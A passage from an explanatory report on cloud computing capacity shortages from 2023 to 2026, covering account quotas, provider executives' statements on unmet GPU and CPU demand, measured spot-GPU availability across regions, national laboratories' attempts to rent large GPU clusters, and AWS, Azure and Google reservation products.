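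π = λ(1 − πᵈ)

where π is the share of servers that are full and λ is the demand, with 1 meaning just enough work to keep every server busy. A request fails if all d attempts hit full servers, which happens with probability πᵈ.

With λ at 1 and one attempt each, half of the servers are full and half of the requests fail. With two attempts each, only 38% of requests fail, but 62% of the servers are full, so a customer who still tries only once fails 62% of the time. Extra attempts therefore help the customers who make them partly at the expense of those who don't. If demand is twice what the servers can handle, at least half of the requests fail no matter how many attempts everyone makes. A customer who keeps retrying can still get a server eventually, but not every customer can do so.

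### What a slack quota still limits

On Monday in the three-region example, none of the three quotas was binding, and the account ran one machine. The quotas still capped the account at 12 machines, or about $15,900 a day, however much hardware became available. With quotas of 40 per region, the account would still have run only one machine that day, but the cap would have been 120 machines, or about $158,500 a day.

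Whether a quota binds therefore depends on whether the owner cares about the number of machines running on Monday or the maximum that could ever run. Extra quota would not change Monday's total, but each extra unit would raise the maximum by one machine until the budget runs out. An owner worried about a runaway script, or about an agent that retries and holds on to what it gets, should care more about the maximum, since waiting six days may be enough to reach it from Monday's total.

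The account's maximum changes if its quota does. AWS can raise quotas automatically, so after a few busy Fridays the maximum could be above 12 even though nobody requested an increase.

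## The accelerator shortage from 2023 to 2026

No large cloud provider publishes how many machines it has free, so the three-region example used invented numbers. But executives at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, talk to investors every quarter about supply, and they have repeatedly said that it isn't keeping up with demand. They mostly mean the supply of accelerators, which are GPUs and other chips designed for AI, such as Amazon's Trainium. In 2026 ordinary processors (CPUs) also ran short.

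People use the word "shortage" for three different conditions:

| Condition | What the customer finds | Effect on an account with spare quota |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has sold its large blocks of machines years ahead | No long contract for thousands of GPUs is on offer | Little direct effect, since single machines may still be free |
| No on-demand machine is free now | A capacity error | Capacity binds, and more quota does not help |
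| Prices are high | The machine starts but costs more | The budget may bind before the quota does |

These conditions often occur together, but they don't have to. A provider that has sold every large block for next year may still keep some machines for on-demand customers. On-demand machines can run out in one zone while the list price stays the same. When components get more expensive, prices can rise even where machines are available.

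### Chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, 2023 and 2024

An H100 package holds a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory right next to it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPUs, joins these chips on a thin base of silicon using a method it calls CoWoS. Demand for GPUs jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and TSMC could not expand its packaging lines fast enough. In September 2023, its chairman, Mark Liu, said that CoWoS was the bottleneck, that TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and that the problem should ease in about a year and a half.

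High-bandwidth memory was also scarce. SK Hynix, its leading maker, announced in May 2024 that it had sold all of its 2024 output and nearly all of its 2025 output.

Neither problem went away completely. In June 2026, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reported that growing memory and packaging bottlenecks were affecting companies' access to GPUs and the prices clouds charged. But by then the largest cloud providers had run into other limits.

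### Power and finished data centres, 2025 and 2026

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, gave the clearest statement of the change on an earnings call in October 2025. She said the company had spent the past few years short of "the space or the power" to put GPUs and CPUs in, and not really short of the chips themselves (Microsoft, 2025). By this account, Microsoft was already short of space or power while other buyers were still waiting for chips. That is plausible, because Microsoft is one of Nvidia's largest customers and Nvidia probably filled its orders sooner than most.

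Chips have shorter lead times than data centres, so a provider can end up with GPUs it has nowhere to plug in. This has reportedly happened at Amazon. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails seen by Business Insider. According to the emails, AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 server racks in August 2026, and about $3 billion worth a month after that. Some of its American sites lacked the power to run them, so AWS stored racks in warehouses. One Amazon team complained that there was no clear forecast for installing all the GPUs.

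An Amazon spokesperson defended storing finished racks as "best business practice". The dollar figures cover everything AWS expected to receive early, so they do not measure how many GPUs are idle at any one time or for how long. AWS is also installing chips quickly. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on October 29 that it installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is roughly 6,200 a day. Even so, GPUs in a warehouse do not help a customer whose request has just failed, and neither would more Nvidia chips if the region has no power left to run them.

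Microsoft has also been building fast. On its July call, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company had added 88 data centres in the year to June and had nearly halved the time from a GPU's delivery to its first use in its largest regions (Microsoft, 2026). This still didn't produce a surplus, and Hood said the extra capacity Azure gained during the quarter was "quickly monetized", meaning that customers bought it almost at once.

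Microsoft also rents capacity from other companies, and some of it has arrived late. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, less than analysts had predicted. Hood attributed the shortfall partly to the late deliveries. A shortage of finished data centres was therefore still limiting capacity that autumn.

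### Memory prices and ordinary processors, 2026

In 2026 memory became expensive for the whole computer industry. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* that Nadella blamed the cost of memory and storage for high PC prices and weak PC sales. Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licences fell 22% in a year.

Cloud providers also paid more for servers. In July, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion. Jassy attributed the increase to the price of memory and other components (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). If that explains the whole increase, the extra $20 billion covers higher prices for the same machines and does not relieve the shortage. Customers bear some of the cost. Hood said in July that Microsoft's newer contracts reflect the higher component prices.

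CPUs became scarce largely because of AI agents. An agent that writes a program also has to run it, and most programs run on CPUs. Companies that train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, also run such programs on a large scale. Jassy said both add to demand for AWS's ordinary machines, and Nadella said that for running agents, CPUs are "just as important as GPUs". Data centres used to have four or eight GPUs for every CPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers*, which relays reporting by The Information, that ratio is moving closer to one to one.

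The same article reports that AWS told its own engineers at a meeting in May 2026 to waste less CPU capacity so that customers would have enough. Engineers who used to get a machine within hours were waiting days. These internal waits are weak evidence of how long a paying customer would have waited, but they suggest that AWS was worried about running out of its most common kind of machine.

#### Azure's regional shortages

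In late July 2025, a jump in demand used up the available machines in Azure's East US region, according to TrustedTech's *Azure Capacity Issues*. For more than a week, customers who tried to create or change virtual machines got AllocationFailed errors. TrustedTech reports that Microsoft confirmed its pools of general-purpose machines were "highly constrained". These were not GPU machines, but TrustedTech believes that Microsoft's own AI expansion took up some of the room in East US.

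By early 2026, UK South had a similar shortage. Microsoft temporarily stopped accepting new deployments there of GPU machines and machines with AMD processors. Customers who turned to nearby UK West found a shortage there too, and Microsoft now suggests Sweden or Norway as the backup for UK South.

TrustedTech is a Microsoft reseller that sells advice on this kind of problem, so it has some interest in making the shortages sound serious. But its account fits what Hood told investors, and a week of failures in a major region would be hard to invent. Microsoft added capacity worldwide throughout this period, but that did not help customers who needed a machine in East US that week.

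### What the providers say about unmet demand

Microsoft has pushed back its forecasts of when supply will catch up with demand. In October 2025, Hood expected Azure to be short of capacity until at least the end of June 2026. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," she told one analyst. In July 2026 she described demand as exceeding supply in "a relatively extreme moment", and in October she said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

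Amazon's forecasts extend further ahead. Jassy said in July 2026 that even $220 billion of spending would leave AWS without enough capacity for that year's demand, and that he expected the same in 2027. He made his best-known remark on October 23, on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the capacity for 2026 was gone, 2027 was "largely sold out", and so was "a good chunk of 2028". He also said that AWS had sold "all the big chunks", but added, "We always leave a certain amount for on demand". Headlines nevertheless reported that AWS had sold out, among them The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*.

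So Jassy's remark is mainly about large blocks of GPUs. A startup that wants 10,000 GPUs for all of 2027 may find that AWS has none left to sell, but whether someone can get a single eight-GPU machine this afternoon depends on how much capacity AWS holds back, which Jassy did not specify. The remark doesn't show how often on-demand requests fail, which takes actual launch attempts to measure.

Alphabet reported the same kind of gap in February 2025, when its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said Google's cloud business had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity. That October, she said she expected supply to remain tight through 2026. Alphabet spent over $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

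#### Who gets the scarce machines

During a shortage, a cloud provider has to divide its capacity between customers and its own products. Hood said in October 2025 that Microsoft would balance Azure's growth against the needs of its own applications, its research and the replacement of old servers. In July 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report in which Microsoft executives said that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, gets computing power before Azure's customers do. Over the same period, AWS was asking its own engineers to use less computing power so that customers could have more, though the request concerned CPUs and internal development work.

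TrustedTech adds that Azure customers with large contracts fare better in a shortage than those who pay as they go. It bases this on support forums and its own clients' experience, and concedes that Microsoft does not explicitly publish such a policy. If TrustedTech is right, two accounts with the same quota could send the same request and get different results.

Large contracts can also tie up hardware that nobody is using. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, an average of nearly $7 billion a year, whether or not it uses the capacity, as Herrera reports from the company's share prospectus. Such a customer has every reason to use what it has paid for, but the provider counts the capacity as sold either way.

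### Falling H100 prices and doubts about demand

H100 rental prices fell between 2023 and 2025, so the shortage did not get steadily worse for every kind of GPU. In 2023, renting one H100 from a smaller GPU cloud could cost around $8 an hour. By late 2024, several of these companies charged about $2. AWS cut the on-demand price of its eight-H100 machine by up to 44% in June 2025, but the lowest list price Sochat and Milroy give for it still works out at $6.88 an hour per GPU.

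The fall in H100 prices suggests that in 2024 and early 2025, a customer willing to shop around could get an H100 much more easily than in 2023. It does not prove that GPUs in general had become plentiful. Nvidia had newer models by then, so the H100 was worth less to customers who could get one of those. The price of a GPU at a small cloud is also weak evidence of whether Azure has one free in US West 2, and a customer whose data and credentials are all on Azure may not be able to move.

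By July 2026 the market had tightened again, in Hood's view. She told analysts that they could see the shortage in "the pricing that's occurring in the spot market for assets". She probably meant the prices buyers pay for hardware or computing power they need immediately, not the prices of Azure's discounted spot machines.

Executives have a reason to stress unmet demand, because it justifies their spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, according to Amazon (2026). Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it released those results, and D'Innocenzio attributes this partly to worry about how much cash it is spending on AI.

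Sales figures partly support the executives. AWS's revenue grew 39% in a year and Azure's grew 48%, so customers are buying most of what the two companies install. But revenue doesn't measure how much more customers would have bought, and neither company has said how many requests it turns away. Unmet demand is also easy to overcount, because a company may ask three providers for the same 10,000 GPUs and get them from one, leaving the other two with unfilled orders.

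Investors' doubts are mostly about the future. On the July call, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too many data centres or chips. Hood answered that most of the spending goes on GPUs and CPUs, which Microsoft can order at fairly short notice, so it could buy fewer. Nadella added that everyone was reading about 1873, the year a railway-building boom ended in a financial panic. On CNN that week, he had declined to rule out an AI bubble and said that AI would have to lift growth across the economy for things to end well.

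One worry is that much of the demand comes from a few AI companies that have committed to spend far more than they earn. Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts grew by 84% in the year to June 2026, but by only 25% excluding OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, a lot of capacity that now counts as sold would become available to others. Hood's answer to Moerdler suggests that this might not leave data centres full of unused machines, because Microsoft would also slow its purchases.

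In October 2025, Foley (2025) wrote in *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* that the effect on current and future Azure customers was unclear. A year later there was somewhat more evidence that a shortage on this scale reaches ordinary customers. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), published in November, reports that engineers discussing Jassy's remark had trouble getting on-demand capacity even for ordinary EC2 machines, and described similar problems at other providers. Such a discussion can't show how common the problem is, but these engineers wanted ordinary machines rather than large blocks of 2027 capacity, and AWS says it always keeps some ordinary machines for on-demand customers.

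## How often a GPU launch succeeds: the measurements

To measure how often GPU launches fail, someone has to send requests on a schedule and record both the successes and the failures. Forum complaints can't provide a failure rate because they leave out the successes. The customer who tried for four days to start a G4 or G5 machine in Sydney wrote about it, but anyone whose machine started there that week had no reason to post.

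The success rate also depends on how often the customer retries. Suppose a zone has no free machines for 10 hours of the day and plenty for the other 14. A script that retries every ten seconds during the shortage fails 3,600 times before it gets a machine, so over 99.9% of its requests fail. A customer who sends one request an hour all day fails 10 times out of 24, or 42%. Researchers mostly report something close to the hourly customer's success rate of 58%, which is the share of time when machines were available.

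The measurements are also mostly of spot machines, because engineers who design software to run on cheap, unreliable hardware need to know how unreliable it is and so keep records.

### Spot H100s and B200s in 2026

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SkyNomad*, describe a system that moves long AI jobs from region to region to keep them on spot machines. They recorded how many of 16 Google machines, each with one H100, were available at each moment over seven days. Their records cover 13 locations, which the paper calls regions in one place and zones in another. The names they give are those of zones, and the zones differed enormously:

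| Zone | Availability of the 16 spot machines |
|---|---|
| asia-south2-b (Delhi) | Generally available |
| us-central1-a (Iowa) | Mostly available, but Google often took machines back |
| us-east4-b (Virginia) | Available at night, unavailable during the day |
| asia-southeast1-c (Singapore) | Highly available in the first half of the record, completely unavailable in the second |
| us-west1-b (Oregon) | Largely unavailable |

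The Oregon zone is the one where zens could not get an A100. The Singapore zone had almost no shortage in the first three days and constant shortage in the last three, so a test covering only one of those periods could have misled a customer.

Keeping the machines was also a problem. Li and colleagues considered a job that needs 16 machines at once, stops when it loses one, and resumes when all 16 are available again. Its median uninterrupted run ranged from less than an hour in a Belgian zone to more than 20 hours in Delhi. Restarting can use up 5 to 10 minutes of each run, which is a larger share of a short one. The losses also came in bursts. In the Iowa zone, 90% of them fell within 85 hours of a 15-day period, or about a quarter of the time.

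These results don't apply directly to the eight-GPU machines that large training runs use, which were probably harder to get because they usually need an empty server. But a customer who wanted only one small machine would have succeeded more often than one who needed 16 together.

Spot H100s were also scarce on AWS. In *ShuntServe*, Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026) checked hourly how many GPU machines of each type were available in AWS's us-west-2 region, also in Oregon, from March 13 to 18, 2026. H100s were available 28.64% of the time, or about 41 of 144 hours. The team never got a B200. Availability was often steadier for machines with smaller GPUs, in AWS's g5, g6 and g6e families, and some were available when the bigger ones were not.

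Six days in one region is a small sample, and the 144 hourly checks are not independent, because one long shortage can account for dozens of failures in a row. A different week might have given a very different percentage for H100s. The difference between GPU models is more convincing, since the team checked all of them in the same region during the same days. A customer who accepts a smaller GPU may therefore get a machine when H100 requests fail.

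### Older records from AWS and Google

The most useful older measurements come from *SkyServe* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for running AI models on spot machines in several regions and clouds. In one AWS record, every zone in the region was out of spot GPUs 33.1% of the time. In a separate live test, us-west-2 had none 21% of the time. That is much better than the H100 result for the same region in 2026, but the difference doesn't show that the shortage got worse, because several of the *SkyServe* records cover V100s, an older and much less powerful GPU.

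Some of the 33.1% may be due to quotas rather than a shortage. Mao and colleagues attribute such gaps to a region running out of capacity "or quota issues", without separating the two. An account that reaches its regional spot quota gets refusals in every zone at once, so a record of only whether each launch succeeded would look the same as one from a region with no hardware.

In the records that Mao and colleagues compare, spot GPUs were available between 16.7% and 90.4% of the time, whereas spot CPU machines were available between 95.6% and 99.9% of the time. The GPU machines were on AWS and the CPU machine type is one of Google's, so the difference in provider could explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

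In the same paper, Mao and colleagues ran an AI service entirely on spot machines, using AWS's standard tool for keeping a group of machines running. 49.4% of users' requests to the AI model failed or timed out because too few machines were running to answer them. This figure does not measure how often requests to launch machines failed.

### Why shortages cluster within a region

When a cloud provider takes back one spot machine, it usually takes back others in the same zone soon after. Mao and colleagues tracked 16 V100 machines in three AWS zones for three weeks. After AWS took back one machine in a zone, it took back at least one more within five minutes in 83% to 97% of cases. The pattern was weaker and more variable in a three-day record of four larger machines in six Google zones, where further losses followed within 150 seconds in 34% to 95% of cases.

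Mao and colleagues compared eight AWS zones in three regions over two months. Zones in the same region tended to lose V100s at the same times, but losses in different regions showed little or no correlation. Li and colleagues likewise found that Google rarely took H100s back in several regions at once.

This is partly because the supply of each spot type rises and falls with demand for that type, as Jeong and colleagues point out. If one customer starts a large group of V100 machines, the provider may have to take back several spot machines at once. Demand in a region probably also follows local working hours, which would explain why the Virginia zone had H100s at night and none during the day.

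Customers can also spread a shortage. Someone who can't get a machine in one zone can easily try another zone in the same region, where their data is close by and the same quota applies. Moving to another region is harder because the customer needs quota there and may have to copy a lot of data. This probably keeps many shortages within one region, though Azure had shortages in both UK South and UK West in early 2026.

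A little arithmetic shows how much the clustering matters. Suppose each of two zones is out of machines for a share p of the time, and the correlation between them is r, where 0 means that shortages in one are unrelated to shortages in the other and 1 means that they always coincide. The share of time when both are out is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If p is 33.1% and r is 0, both zones are out 11% of the time. If r is 0.3, the level at which Mao and colleagues begin to highlight correlations in their comparison, both are out 17.6% of the time. If r is 1, the figure is 33.1%, so the second zone doesn't help.

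### Searching several regions

If shortages in different regions are unrelated, the chance that every region is out shrinks quickly as a customer adds more. With k regions, each out of machines for a share p of the time, it is pᵏ. The table applies this to two of the measured rates, as if every region were like the one in the study:

| Regions searched | No machine anywhere, if each region is out 33.1% of the time | No machine anywhere, if each region is out 71.4% of the time, as with H100s in us-west-2 |
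|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 25.9% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 13.2% |
| 14 | Nearly 0 | 0.9% |

The actual records fit the first column fairly well. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work found spot machines available close to 99% of the time when a customer searched more than four regions, and their own H100 records showed similar availability with six. So a customer who fails a third of the time in one region might fail only one time in a hundred by searching several. Provisioning tools can automate this search.

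The calculation could be much too optimistic for the scarcest GPUs, because it assumes that shortages are local, and a model could be scarce worldwide. Correlations wouldn't reveal this, because they measure whether availability changes at the same times. If B200s were unavailable everywhere all week, their availability wouldn't change, so there would be no correlation to measure, even though a search of a hundred regions would find none. Jeong and colleagues checked only one region, so their failure to get a B200 there is consistent with either a local or a worldwide shortage.

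Searching across regions also costs money. The Delhi zone had the best H100 availability in Li and colleagues' examples, but its spot price was four times that of the cheapest region and close to the on-demand price. Moving a job also means transferring its saved state, which can be about 500 GB when fine-tuning a medium-sized language model. Li and colleagues estimate that this transfer costs about $10 from the United States to Europe and $40 from Asia to the United States. That is small for a job on expensive GPUs, but a job that moves several times a day incurs it each time.

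The customer also needs quota in every region searched, which raises the maximum number of machines the account can run. A quota of four machines in each of six regions would allow 24 in total.

### On-demand requests

On-demand launches probably succeed more often than these spot figures suggest, since spot customers are usually among the first to go without GPUs in a shortage. Azure is a partial exception because it rents out its idle buffers as spot machines.

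How much more often on-demand launches succeed is unclear. Li and colleagues assume that on-demand machines are always available. Mao and colleagues write that they typically are, if the customer searches across regions and clouds. For many GPUs, these may be reasonable assumptions for designing software, but neither is a measurement. The first is also sometimes false, since some customers could not get an on-demand A100 from Google.

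These studies don't count on-demand requests and refusals. The providers have such counts, though the graph that Azure's engineers published has no scale. An outsider could make a rough count for one zone by launching AWS's eight-H100 machine every hour for a week and stopping it after five minutes each time. At the lowest list price of $55.04 an hour, this would cost about $770 if every launch succeeded, and less if some failed. The tester would need enough quota, and would briefly keep the machine from someone who wanted to use it.

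In the absence of such a count, the best on-demand evidence comes from two American national laboratories that tried to rent large GPU clusters.

#### Oak Ridge, 2023

*Evaluating the Cloud for Capability Class Leadership Workloads* (Lange, Papatheodore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AWS, Azure and Google Cloud could run the kind of simulation that normally needs a supercomputer. The team paid on-demand prices and gave the providers about a week to prepare. They planned to start with 16 machines and work up to 4,096. The budget ruled out the largest sizes, and the clouds didn't have enough machines available even for the reduced plan.

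All three providers first told the team that it could have at most 32 machines with A100s. AWS supplied 32. Google could not supply any, so the team used V100s there. Azure arranged a reservation for 256 machines, but the team still had difficulty reaching 128 because of capacity constraints. The team eventually ran one application on 256 Azure machines, with 2,048 GPUs in all.

Lange and colleagues set out to act as ordinary customers, but the providers' support staff were trying to find capacity for them, so an ordinary customer would probably have done no better. The team blamed demand for AI training and the providers' practice of keeping little spare hardware to save money. They did not report how many launches they attempted or what share failed, so their result doesn't give a success rate. The result is also more than three years old, and A100s are no longer the GPUs in highest demand.

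#### Livermore, 2025

Sochat and colleagues had a smaller target of 256 GPUs on each of the same three clouds, or 32 machines with eight GPUs each. They wanted the newest model they could get in that quantity, but no cloud could offer 256 of any recent model, so they settled for the V100, which was three generations old. It had some advantages, since all three clouds offered it and much of the team's software was already well tested on it.

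Azure and Google supplied the V100s without quota or provisioning problems, but AWS was harder. In early August, most likely in 2024, the team requested a small AWS reservation to develop and test its software on GPUs. AWS never granted it, so the team had to go without testing. The team instead got a 48-hour block in the last week of August. The researchers describe having to be "on call" for GPU capacity outside normal working hours.

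Even then, the team couldn't run its molecular simulation on the largest AWS cluster because it couldn't get enough GPUs. Some of the trouble had other causes. An erroneously created placement group left one GPU cluster only partly built. The team also had to abandon a second way of running GPU clusters because it couldn't combine the old V100 drivers with newer software.

Money was not the main obstacle. The team had budgeted $49,000 for each cloud but spent $31,565 on AWS, partly because it could not run everything it had planned. Sochat and colleagues write that researchers often can't get newer GPUs at the scale they need "regardless of ability to pay".

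This is one team's experience, and the paper does not explain how the team learned that newer GPUs were unavailable. The providers may have refused launches, reservations or quota, or their staff may have advised against trying. Still, two clouds could supply 256 V100s with little difficulty when none could supply 256 newer GPUs, so a customer willing to use old hardware faced a much milder shortage.

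### The bill for machines that never arrived

A failed launch of one machine normally costs nothing, but the customer pays for a partly filled cluster while waiting for the remaining machines. Sochat and Milroy report that cluster software may wait up to 30 or 35 minutes for them before timing out.

The Livermore researchers have published two different figures for what such a wait cost them. Sochat and colleagues write that they tried to recreate a "size 256" cluster on EKS, AWS's service for running Kubernetes, and paid "upwards of 2.5k" while waiting for machines that never came. In a later paper, Sochat and Milroy give the charge as $4,000. This is almost certainly the same event, since they cite the earlier study for the figure and both worked on it. Neither paper explains the difference. "Upwards of 2.5k" could mean $4,000, but the true cost is uncertain by at least $1,500.

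It is also unclear whether these were GPU machines. "Size 256" could refer to the team's largest GPU clusters, which had 256 GPUs across 32 machines, or to its largest CPU clusters, which had 256 machines. At the list prices in the study, a 35-minute wait with all but one machine running would cost about $620 for the GPU cluster and $430 for the CPU cluster. A $2,500 bill would take at least five such waits, or one much longer wait. If these were CPU machines, the bill is evidence of the cost of waiting for a cluster, but not of a GPU shortage.

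Oak Ridge had run into the same problem on a larger scale. Lange and colleagues estimate that they spent about $50,000 on idle machines, though the providers later reimbursed most of it. Some machines sat idle because their clusters were incomplete, while others were faulty or took several minutes to set up after billing had begun. In one case, the team's job scheduler expected a different amount of memory than the machines reported, so it kept discarding them and requesting new ones, while users saw only that their jobs had stalled.

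Sochat and Milroy don't think providers mean to charge for idle machines in this way, and blame how clouds allocate and bill for hardware. Supercomputer centres usually queue a job and start it when all the machines it needs are free. Sochat and colleagues would like clouds to do the same and give customers an estimated start time. They consider AWS's Capacity Blocks, which let customers book GPUs for a later date, an improvement, but think the service covers too few machine types and limits how many a customer can book.

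## Reservations and scheduled capacity

Capacity Blocks are one of several products for customers who can't risk a capacity error. The customer pays the provider to hold machines, starting either immediately or at a later date. Some of these products are exempt from ordinary GPU quotas, so an account can use them to run more machines than its quota allows. They add no hardware, so the shortage affects them too. According to InfoQ, AWS has already sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027.

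### Discounts that hold no hardware

Some products with "reserved" in their name don't reserve any machines. AWS and Azure both sell Reserved Instances, which lower the price of a machine type for customers who commit to one or three years. According to Azure's *On-demand capacity reservation*, the Azure version is only a billing discount. An optional setting gives customers priority for capacity, but Azure doesn't guarantee them a machine. A company could commit to a machine type for three years and still get an AllocationFailed error when it tries to start one.

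AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* explains that a regional Reserved Instance provides only a discount, while a zonal one also reserves capacity in its zone. AWS's Savings Plans, which lower prices for customers who commit to a level of spending, don't reserve capacity.

A capacity reservation holds a machine without lowering its price, but customers can combine it with a discount. On Azure, a customer who reserves capacity for ten machines and has bought Reserved Instances for two of them pays the normal rate for the other eight.

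### Immediate reservations

On AWS, a customer can reserve machines for immediate use by creating an On-Demand Capacity Reservation. The customer specifies an instance type, operating system, zone and number of machines. If AWS accepts the request, it holds the machines until the customer cancels. There is no minimum term.

AWS needs free hardware to create an immediate reservation, so the request can fail for the same reasons as a launch. AWS's *Work with Capacity Reservations* lists a lack of hardware and a lack of quota as reasons. A customer on AWS re:Post's *All Content tagged with Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML* tried to reserve a p4de.24xlarge, which has eight A100s, and got an insufficient capacity error. An immediate reservation therefore does little for someone who can't get a machine now. It is more useful for keeping access to an available machine that will probably be needed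 again later.

AWS charges the on-demand price for a reserved machine whether or not it is running. At the lowest list price for a machine with eight H100s, $55.04 an hour, a week of idle time costs about $9,250. The customer can cancel the reservation at any time to stop the charges for idle machines. Any machines running in the reservation then continue as ordinary on-demand machines.

By default, any machine in the account that matches the reservation's machine type, operating system and zone uses it automatically, even if the machine was already running. If two agents share an account, one agent's machine could therefore take capacity that the owner reserved for the other. The owner can prevent this by making the reservation "targeted", which limits it to launch requests that specify it.

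To make an immediate reservation on Azure, the customer picks one machine size, a location and a quantity. Azure refuses the request if the customer's quota is too small or the location doesn't have enough hardware. A reserved machine costs the same whether it is idle or running, so in Azure's example, a customer who reserves ten machines and starts six pays for all ten.

Azure's reservations don't cover every GPU machine. Azure's documentation for the China regions lists several GPU families as supported, including one with T4s, but not the ND family, which includes Azure's large training machines, such as the ND H200 v5 with eight H200s. The list for other regions may differ. Trial and student accounts can't create reservations.

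Even reserved machines can fail to start. Azure illustrates its guarantee with a customer who has reserved five machines and gets capacity errors for two of them. One starts on a second attempt after 20 minutes, and the customer gets no compensation for it. The other starts an hour after the first error, so a job that needed all five machines would start an hour late. Azure counts 55 minutes of that hour, which lowers the machine's availability for the month to 99.87% and earns the customer a 10% credit.

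Google also sells immediate reservations. Verily's *Compute resource reservations for cloud apps*, a guide for users of a research platform, recommends reservations for work that needs particular machine types or GPUs. Like the other two clouds, Google counts an immediate reservation against quota, charges for reserved machines even when they are idle, and can create the reservation only if the zone has the hardware.

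### Booking GPUs for a later date

An immediate reservation can only hold machines that are available now. A scheduled reservation can also use machines that other customers are due to return before it starts, so a provider may be able to sell one even when it has no machines available today.

AWS introduced Capacity Blocks in 2023 and compared them to hotel bookings, in which a guest picks a date, a length of stay and a type of bed. The first blocks contained only H100 machines in the Ohio region. They lasted one to 14 days, according to Maginative's *Amazon Launches EC2 Capacity Blocks to Meet Surging Demand for AI Compute*, and customers could book up to eight weeks ahead. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024) announced blocks that start within minutes and last up to six months.

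AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* now lists machines with A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300 GPUs or Amazon's own Trainium chips. AWS places the machines in a block close together and connects them with a fast network, as large training runs require. It also sells blocks of UltraServers, which join several instances into one system. The biggest has 72 GPUs and costs about $762 an hour.

According to AWS's *Find and purchase Capacity Blocks*, a customer searches for a block by instance type, number of machines, duration and date range. AWS returns up to six offers, each with a zone, a start time and a price. It doesn't hold an offer while the customer decides, so someone else can buy it first. To buy, the customer submits the offer's ID. AWS confirms the booking at once and charges for the whole period up front. When the block starts, the customer launches machines by specifying the reservation.

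A script or agent can do all this with one command to search and another to buy, but a buyer on AWS's web page has to type "confirm" before the purchase goes through.

Every EC2 Capacity Block ends at 11:30 a.m. UTC. At 11:00, AWS starts shutting down any machines still running so that it can clean them for the next customer, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. A customer who pays for 24 hours therefore gets at most 23.5 hours of use. Training runs need to save their progress before the shutdown begins.

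The minimum block length is a problem for small jobs. One customer on AWS re:Post wanted to try B200s for a few hours, but a block would have to last about a day, which costs roughly $2,370 for one machine at the prices AWS set in July 2026.

AWS also sells scheduled capacity through SageMaker, its machine-learning service, under the name "training plans". For other kinds of machine, including the G family but not the P family, it offers future-dated capacity reservations. A customer who wants L4s can therefore use one, but a customer who wants H100s has to buy a block or a training plan. A future-dated reservation must include at least 32 vCPUs, and the customer commits to keeping it for a certain period.

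Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode* describes calendar mode, Google's main scheduled product. The customer looks up when a region will have the machines, then submits a request for a zone, a number of machines, and a start and end time. Google approves or rejects it within a minute. If the zone won't have enough machines, the request fails. After approving a request, Google creates an empty reservation and fills it with machines at the start time. Some customers aren't eligible and have to contact Google's sales staff, according to Google Cloud's *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode*.

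| | AWS Capacity Blocks | Google calendar mode, for GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | About 30 minutes ahead | 87 hours after the request |
| How far ahead | Up to 8 weeks | Google shows availability up to 60 days ahead |
| Length | 1 to 14 days, or a multiple of 7 days up to 182 | 1 to 90 days |
| Size | Up to 64 machines per block, and 256 on any date across an organisation | Up to 80 machines per request |
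| Price | Depends on supply and demand, fixed at purchase | Below Google's standard price |
| Payment | In full at purchase | From the start time |
| Cancellation | Not allowed | Allowed only in some cases |

Google also has a flex-start mode, in which a request waits until Google can supply the machines, so the customer doesn't choose a start time. The machines then run for up to seven days. This is close to the queue at supercomputer centres that Sochat and colleagues wanted clouds to copy.

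Azure's on-demand reservations start as soon as Azure accepts them and last until the customer deletes them, so a customer can't use one to hold a machine that is in use today but due to be free next week.

### Which bookings a customer can cancel

AWS doesn't let customers cancel a Capacity Block. Google allows cancellation if the start is more than 30 days away. Otherwise, customers can cancel only within 24 hours of approval and at least four days before the start.

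Suppose a customer books machines from Google on March 1. The customer can cancel until around the end of March if the machines are for April 30, but only until March 2 if they are for March 20. The shortest notice Google accepts is 87 hours, which is less than four days, and a customer who books that late can't cancel.

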